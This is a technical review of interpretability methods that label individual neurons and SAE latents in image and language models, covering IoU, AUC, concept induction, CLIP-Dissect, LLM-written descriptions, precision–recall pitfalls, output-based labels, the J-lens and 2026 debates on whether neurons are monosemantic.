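In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, each hidden unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map of activations instead of a single number. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with annotated regions of images. Its dataset merges several collections and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

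For each unit k, Network Dissection finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the map to the size of image x and takes the region above the threshold, M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region annotated with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over the images annotated for that type of concept. The unit receives the label with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04.

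IoU accounts for both kinds of error. If P and R are label precision and label recall, counted in pixels, then 1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1. A unit with P and R of 8% has an IoU of about 0.04, so it would pass. The cut-off has to be low because the activation threshold limits recall. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, a unit that fires on 0.5% of them can cover at most a tenth of it, so its IoU can't go much above 0.1 even if it fires only on the concept. Zhou and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks.

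Network Dissection rotated a layer's activations at random, which leaves the information in them intact, and found that fewer units then matched a concept. Units in these networks evidently line up with human concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. But the method can only choose from its list of concepts, so a unit that detects something else gets a low score or the closest label on the list. For example, people described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

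### Ranking whole images

Outlining regions takes a lot of work, and many image collections record only what each image contains. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) proposed INVERT for these collections. INVERT averages a neuron's activation map into one value per image and scores each concept by AUC, here the probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. It also combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "dog OR llama". There are too many combinations to try all of them, so INVERT extends the most promising ones step by step.

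Labeling methods can be checked on output neurons, because each one stands for a known class. In three classifiers with 1,000 classes each, INVERT named the right class for 73–87% of the output neurons, compared with 19–20% for Network Dissection. In two networks that outline objects, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Output neurons are the easiest to label, since training forces each one to match a class on the list, while a hidden neuron may not match any of them.

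INVERT also tests whether a match could be due to chance. AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the concept. For one neuron, this probability was 0.35 for an unsuitable label and below 0.005 for all of INVERT's labels. However, the candidates included 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. At the usual 5% level, an unrelated neuron would match about 74 of them by chance, so the best match needs a stricter test.

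AUC also doesn't account for how many images a concept covers, and Bykov and colleagues found that single, narrow classes usually had the highest scores. They therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one neuron, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. A broader label for vehicles covered 1.6%, with an AUC of 0.82.

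A label can have very low precision even with an AUC of 0.96. If activations are roughly normally distributed both for images with the concept and for images without it, a threshold that catches 90% of the images with the concept also catches about 10% of the others. If the concept appears in 0.3% of images, only about 3% of the images above the threshold contain it.

### Logical descriptions from a knowledge base

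In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) replaced the short list of concepts with a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined a hidden layer of 64 neurons. For each neuron, they used images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and images that activated it to 20% or less as negative examples.

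People had already listed the objects in each image, and a program matched these objects to classes in the hierarchy. A reasoning system then searched for a logical expression that was true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones, such as "footboard and chain". This procedure is called concept induction. It ranks each expression E by its coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives that satisfy E + negatives that do not) / (all examples)

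The best expression for neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron that fired, but high scores are easy to reach. Negative examples far outnumber positive ones, so an expression that is true of almost no image scores well, and with 2 million classes some will fit by chance.

Tests on new images exposed many of these accidents. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, and only 20 of 50 neurons had confirmed labels. The label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 images found with it activated its neuron.

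### Matching images to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no annotations of its own. It relies on CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder give similar vectors to an image and a caption that fits it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Encode every test image as a vector I_i and every candidate word as a vector T_j, and compute P_ij = I_i · T_j, which measures how well image i matches word j.
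2. Record the neuron's average activation on each image, which gives one list of numbers per neuron.
3. Compare this list with each word's column in P, and give the neuron the word whose column is most similar.

The user can choose the words and the similarity measure. CLIP's mistakes become mistakes in the labels, and specialised subjects may need words or images that CLIP handles poorly.

### Three labels for one neuron

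Dalal and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on their network with 20,000 common English words. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the lists of objects in positive and negative images and asked what distinguished the two. Their 80% rule confirmed GPT-4's labels for 27 neurons, concept induction's for 20 and CLIP-Dissect's for 8. Dalal and colleagues still preferred concept induction, partly because it gave more distinct labels. The three methods labelled neuron 1 as follows.

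| Method | Label | Fires on images of the label | Fires on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | crosswalk | 91.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4 | street scene | 90.5% | 30.4% |
| CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |

CLIP-Dissect's label failed the 80% rule, while the other two passed and then did equally well on a further set of images. But the rule uses only images that match the label, so it measures label recall and not label precision, which is the share of the neuron's firings that are on matching images. If 500 of 10,000 images are street scenes, the neuron fires on about 450 of them and on about 2,890 of the other 9,500, so the precision of a street label is about 14%. If only 1% of images show a crosswalk, the precision of "crosswalk" is about 3%.

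The real figure may be somewhat better. The "other" images came from searches for the other neurons' labels, which included "urban street scene", so some must have shown streets. The percentages also seem to count any activation above zero, although the captions describe a much higher threshold. Strong activations are more reliable, so using the higher threshold might improve the figure.

A label can pass a significance test even when the neuron also fires on most other images. Concept induction labelled neuron 43 "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. In the 80% test, this neuron fired on 95.5% of the images found with that label and on 85.0% of the others. The difference between its activations on the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.00001), but the neuron's firing is almost no evidence that an image shows a central reservation.

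### Error margins

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) proposes attaching an error margin to each label to warn users about false alarms. The margin is the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron above a given threshold. For the crosswalk neuron, 28.2% of images without a crosswalk activate it at all, 6.8% activate it above a fifth of its maximum, and 1.5% above two fifths. Users can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger activation before trusting the label, but this also lowers the label's recall, which the paper reports only for the lowest threshold.

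The margin is easy to misread, and the paper itself does so. Its margin for a neuron labelled "buffet" is 12.4% at a fifth of the maximum, which it takes to mean that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. But the margin is a share of the images without a buffet, whereas the error rate of detections is a share of the firings. To get from one to the other, one needs the share of images with the concept, π, and the label recall, R. With m as the margin,

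label precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)m).

At most 83.6% of the buffet images can pass the threshold, because the rest did not activate the neuron at all. If 1% of images show a buffet, at most 6% of detections are correct.

Margins can also change with the source of the images. The researchers checked their margins on 1,050 photographs from another collection, after paying people to add missing annotations. At a fifth of the maximum, 15 of 33 margins were significantly lower on the new photographs. But the margin for "buffet" rose to 25.8%, and that for "crosswalk" from 6.8% to 16.4%.

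Combining neurons was a more useful way to reduce false alarms. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" fired on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images. Four related neurons fired together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of others. If 5% of images show skyscrapers, requiring all four to fire raises the label's precision from 9% to 24%. That precision is still low, but the increase suggests that an investigator who can read several neurons can recover some of the information missing from one.

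### Labels written by language models

All these procedures choose labels from a supplied vocabulary, though some can combine its terms. A language model can instead write a label in its own words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. The usual procedure is to run a large collection of text through the network, keep the passages that activate a component most strongly, sometimes with a few weaker ones, and ask a language model what they have in common. This requires the text and the component's activations, but no annotation or access to the weights.

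Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of descriptions by hand, so researchers usually have another language model score them. In simulation, the scorer receives a description and a passage and predicts the component's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones c:

r = mean[(a − mean(a))(c − mean(c))] / (σ_a σ_c)

Here σ is the standard deviation, and r is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations.

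Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues used both detection and fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out the ones on which the component should fire. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words fit the description. Some highlights mark words that activated the component, and others mark words that did not. Fuzzing can catch a description that passes detection for the wrong reason, such as one that names the subject of the passages when the component fires only on their commas.

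### How the choice of examples inflates scores

Most components fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no activations. Researchers therefore add passages that activate the component strongly. Bills and colleagues calculated their simulation score from five such passages and five random ones.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong label can get a perfect score on a sample of five top-activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error can show up only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share n of passages do, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 0.5% when n is one in a thousand. Random negatives are too easy because they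 seldom contain the concept or anything like it. To reveal low label recall, the sample needs passages that fit the label but do not activate the component.

Testing a label only on the strongest activations hides low precision. For example, a latent might fire on 1,000 passages. The 50 with the strongest activations are all about tennis, but only 400 of the other 950 are. The label "tennis" then has a precision of 1 on the top 50 passages and 0.45 overall.

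Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures for these weaknesses. They took neurons paired with their correct or best-fitting concepts and altered the list of inputs that counted as having the concept. One test removed a random half of those inputs, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The other doubled the list with random inputs, which simulates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons. The table shows how often some of the scores fell in the experiments, using label precision and label recall as defined earlier.

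| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Label precision alone | 99% | 0% |
| Label recall alone | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 53% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample and failed when half of them were top-activating inputs. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling the list of inputs labelled with it adds another 1%, and a random sample of 25 inputs has a 78% chance of including none of the additions.

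The paper acknowledges that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Even a sound score doesn't show that the network has learned the concept, since labels can score well on networks with random weights.

### Why many studies report only precision

An investigator can estimate a label's precision using only inputs on which the component fires, but estimating recall requires inputs that have the concept, whether or not the component fires on them. If the concept occurs in one text in 10,000, someone would have to check about a million texts to find 100 examples. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on precision because recall requires ground-truth labels, which arbitrary text doesn't have.

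They instead measure how similar in meaning the sentences that activate a component are. Methods can then be compared without writing any labels, but a component that fires on a tenth of all sports reports could score as well as one that fires on all of them. Zhou and colleagues' human check has the same limitation, because their raters saw only image patches that activated the unit strongly.

A language model can reduce the work of testing a label by writing inputs that contain the concept. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow, because they leave out other inputs that activate the component. A full test therefore needs generated or annotated examples of the concept to measure recall, and a sample of real inputs that activate the component to measure precision.

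### Tests that measure both errors

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on 300 neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. The descriptions came from the 0.6% of neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, so they were supposedly the best. To measure recall, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure precision, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

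Label precision averaged 0.50 and label recall averaged 0.64. (The paper swaps the two terms.) On average, half of the words that activated a neuron fell outside its description, and the neuron did not activate on about a third of the words that the description covered. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not "herself", and also activated in a sentence about a doorknob.

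The descriptions were still far better than chance, with an F1 of 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons. Among these neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the reliable descriptions, although all the scores were already high. The researchers also changed neurons' activations in tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and found no evidence that the neurons controlled the concepts in their descriptions. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are both old, so the results may not apply to newer models, such as those in Goodfire's 2026 tests of neuron descriptions.

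When a component does not activate on an input that fits its description, either the description is too broad or the component is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by testing reliability without a description. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated an SAE latent and asked it for 10 new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This is the recall of a hypothetical label that covers exactly the passages like the original 15.

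The method was applied to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 whose descriptions had high automatic scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were relevant, people compared them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that had activated it.

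Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell in all seven SAE designs the researchers tested, including Matryoshka. Absorption by more specific latents is a plausible cause. These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because the researchers left out rare latents and those that didn't reliably fire on shortened versions of their own passages, which together made up 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The figures also can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' recall of 0.64, since a written description usually covers more than the passages it was based on.

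Labels for image models show similar errors. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image models and had GPT-4.1 label the latents for synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite photographs. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each label applied to up to 100 images that activated the latent and up to 100 that didn't. They compared ways to choose contrasting images, and the best labels for each kind of image had these average scores, after swapping their terms for precision and recall.

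| Images | Label precision | Label recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Tissue slides | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Satellite photographs | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Guessing would give an F1 of 0.5. For facial attributes with known names, the correct labels scored 0.88, so the judge's errors explain only part of the shortfall.

Label recall is much higher on the balanced test sets than it would be in ordinary use. The averages for faces imply that GPT-4.1 found the labelled concept in about 25% of the images that didn't activate the latent. At these rates, if a latent fires on 100 of 10,000 images, GPT-4.1 would find the concept in about 69 of those and about 2,475 of the other 9,900, so label recall would be below 3%.

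The study also found that labels can be worse when they are written from the images that activate a latent most strongly. For tissue slides, these labels had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for labels written from a random selection of the top 60%. A latent for pale staining, for example, may fire most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but not typical of the concept. Using strongly activating images improved the labels for the synthetic faces, which include fewer atypical images of this kind.

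Adding contrasting images also affected the labels. For faces, random images that didn't activate the latent raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.66. Generated pairs of faces that differed only in the concept raised it to 0.67, but such pairs made labels worse for tissue and satellite images, possibly because some concepts are harder to remove from an image. Glasses are easy to remove from a face, whereas it is unclear what should replace the water in a photograph of open water.

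### Labels based on a component's effects

A label based on inputs can be accurate and still leave out what a component does to the network's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes words about war more likely in the output. Together, these two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

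They propose two ways to find such effects. VocabProj takes the component's direction v and applies the last step of the language model, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U is the model's table of output weights. The highest and lowest entries of w show which tokens the component promotes and suppresses most. TokenChange measures the effect directly by setting the component to a high activation while the model processes 32 short prompts and recording which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

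The researchers tested each label on inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the network wrote text with the component amplified, and a judge had to pick this text out from two other sets written with other components amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

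Labels written from top-activating passages did better than VocabProj and TokenChange labels on the input test but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, 86% of the passage-based labels passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For latents from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, 49% passed the output test, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Labels that combined input and output evidence usually did best on both tests. The input test is lenient because a label passes if inputs that fit it raise the average activation at all, so an 86% pass rate is compatible with precision and recall as low as those Huang and colleagues measured.

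The two approaches also need different access. VocabProj requires weights but no inputs, so an investigator can use it to label a component without having any text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to find inputs that activated some Gemma-2 latents that had appeared to be dead. TokenChange works with ordinary prompts, but the investigator must be able to change activations and see the scores of the output tokens.

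## Surveys of individual neurons in large language models

When Huang and colleagues published their poor results for GPT-2 XL in 2023, most interpretability researchers already doubted that single neurons in a language model had clear meanings. Shone and Dunlap trace this doubt to a few observations. Neurons fired on inputs that seemed unrelated, and descriptions of them changed when researchers used different texts. Representations appeared to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some operations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

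Early counts were discouraging too. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers blamed superposition, in which a neuron can represent an arbitrary mix of concepts, and turned to SAEs to separate the concepts before studying them.

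Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, thinks the field misread this evidence, and several studies tested parts of that claim in the following weeks. The claim matters for concept recovery because neurons are part of the network and need no extra training, whereas an SAE's latents may be products of the SAE. Researchers can also count a model's neurons, unlike its concepts, and report what share have good labels. However, even a complete set of neuron labels could miss a concept that the network spreads over many neurons.

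### The two poles of a neuron

The neurons of a transformer sit in its MLP layers, which alternate with the layers that move information between tokens. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the vector entering the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate, because SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. If g·x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation has a size of only about 0.3 in both cases.

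The same neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls these its two poles and labels them separately. Separate labels make sense because the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. By the same estimate, about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing, then related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", later also "diy", and then also "do it yourself". Since "do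 it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which belongs to the image model InceptionV1 and fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026) describes the new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. The neuron's positive pole detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, and its negative pole detects round things such as balls and wheels. Researchers had misread the neuron partly because they studied artificial images optimised to activate it. The model's training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images.

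### How far the estimate depends on thresholds

A neuron of this kind is almost never at exactly zero, so someone has to decide which activations count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If the weak activations count, the neuron responds to several related subjects instead of one. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of the neurons in the sets examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. These samples were small, and Cammarata warns that the percentages are only rough.

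The results also depend on the auditing tool. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one meaning in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons will still have two meanings, one for each sign. The 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, which also came from an older model, weaker tools and a different standard of success.

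Deciding which meanings are related is harder. Almost any two topics can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so an imaginative investigator will rarely judge a neuron's meanings to be an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata's best answer is to watch neurons develop during training. If a neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", the chain was not just invented afterwards. Cammarata reports seeing this pattern everywhere, but a stricter test would also give investigators artificial mixtures of meanings from several neurons and measure how often they judged those coherent.

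According to 高, Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons by cutting an InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were still readable but covered broader concepts, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence that networks merge related concepts when neurons are scarce, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. Elhage and colleagues' toy network had nothing to merge because the concepts it had to store were unrelated by design. A language model's many unrelated facts may resemble that case more closely than curves do.

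### Goodfire's measurements on one model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what the essay had mostly shown through examples. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. A separate shared expert processes every token.

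The first experiment tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss is normally 2, it rises to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 6%. Most of the chosen experts' activations evidently contribute little to ordinary predictions.

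However, an average can hide serious damage on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the results depend crucially on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen, so the author calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The reply also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

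To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later components used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

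### What the 95% and the 73% measure

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison text was random.

Random text is an easy comparison, as it is in the five-passage scores, because it seldom contains anything close enough to the description to expose a mistake. If a neuron fires only on Colorado but its description reads "places in the western United States", the test would need passages about somewhere like Utah to show that the description is too broad.

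The figure also leaves label recall almost undetermined. Suppose that half of the test passages activate the neuron, and that the judge is right 95% of the time on each half. If the neuron fires on one ordinary passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 ordinary passages the judge will pick out 95 of the 100 that activate it and about 5,000 that don't, so label recall is about 2%. If instead all of the judge's errors were missed firings, accuracy on the test passages would still be 95%, but label recall would be 100%.

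In the more demanding simulation test, the judge uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and these estimates replace the real activations when the network runs. Ablating a neuron raises the loss, and good estimates should lower it again. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the estimates reversed 73% of the loss increase that could be reversed at all. Unlike the correlation score that Bills and colleagues used, this measure gives most weight to errors that affect the network's output.

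The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions capture something about what causes a neuron's extreme activations. This result and the simulation result both concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which make up 6% of the total. A description can be excellent for those activations but explain little of the other 94%.

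### Labelling neurons by what they add

The cat-and-car neuron and the Colorado neuron are puzzling because of the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap, in the first part of their November 2026 study, looked at outputs instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires on two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron makes "John" more likely, for the tool John the Ripper in the first and for Saint John in the second. An automatic description written from the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. The gate is open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so "John" corresponds to the negative of its output vector.

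Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with neurons firing on many unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. The figure is a share of sampled cases, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's share of poles.

Shone and Dunlap answered the other two objections in a similar way. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the second part of the study, they report that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, which suggests that what they read from these vectors affects what the model does.

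### How the J-lens works

To read an output vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. It belongs to a family of tools called lenses, which, as mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, explains, usually turn activations into a ranking of tokens. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the middle of the model directly by the final output weights, much as VocabProj does. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. The J-lens estimates how the later layers would transform the vector:

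1. Run a prompt through the model and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t. Use gradients to calculate how a small change in each entry of the residual stream there would change each entry of the final residual stream, at position t and at every later position t′. The result is a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one table per layer, J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.
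3. Multiply the vector h by this table, rescale the result as the model normally would, and multiply by the output weights W_U. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, W_U · norm(J_ℓ h).
4. Sort the tokens by score. The top few words are the reading.

The J-lens and the logit lens can rank different words first for the same neuron. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and a neuron in a middle layer adds the vector (1, 0) to it. In the last layer, the first entry makes the model output "blue" and the second makes it output "John", but the layers in between move the first entry's value to the second, multiplied by 0.8. The logit lens ranks "blue" first. The J-lens multiplies the neuron's vector by the table, gets (0, 0.8), and ranks "John" first.

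The average in step 2 removes the influence of particular prompts. On a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both what a vector generally disposes the model to say and how the model is using it at that moment. To read a neuron, one replaces h with the neuron's output vector, given the appropriate sign.

The J-lens has limits that affect the 1% figure. It produces single tokens, so without an extension it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The Anthropic paper also finds that the lens can't read most of the features a model represents. For example, a neuron that tracks grammar or line length may be useful without making any particular word more likely, and the lens is then a poor guide to whether the neuron has one function or two.

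Some of the noise is avoidable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a few token positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one table per layer, and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

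### A replication on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (without separate experts) and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9%, Goodfire's figure, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

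The share fell with model size in all four dense families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. The number of such neurons still rose, because larger models have many more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
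| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that are active is useful for judging whether a typical neuron is idle most of the time. The number of active neurons matters more for explaining what a model did, because even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would be 286,000 labels to read for one token.

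The replication also suggests that Goodfire's figure for its own model, 7.8% of neurons, is too low. That figure excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises it to about 18%. This is consistent with a shared expert of about 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, including the shared expert's, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss. By this measure, the model is still sparse, and sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

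A neuron inside an expert can look selective because of the tokens it receives. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, and if these are already alike, the neuron's strongest activations will fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the grouping. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, and that model has not yet been checked.

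None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one main job, because a network could use few neurons per token even if each neuron had several unrelated meanings. The post promises a labelling study of that claim and invites Goodfire to respond, but neither the study nor a reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Circuits built from neurons

A single narrow behaviour requires far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for instance, "are" should be more likely than "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the rate at which its activation shifted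 the model's output towards one verb form over the other. The highest-scoring neurons formed the circuit.

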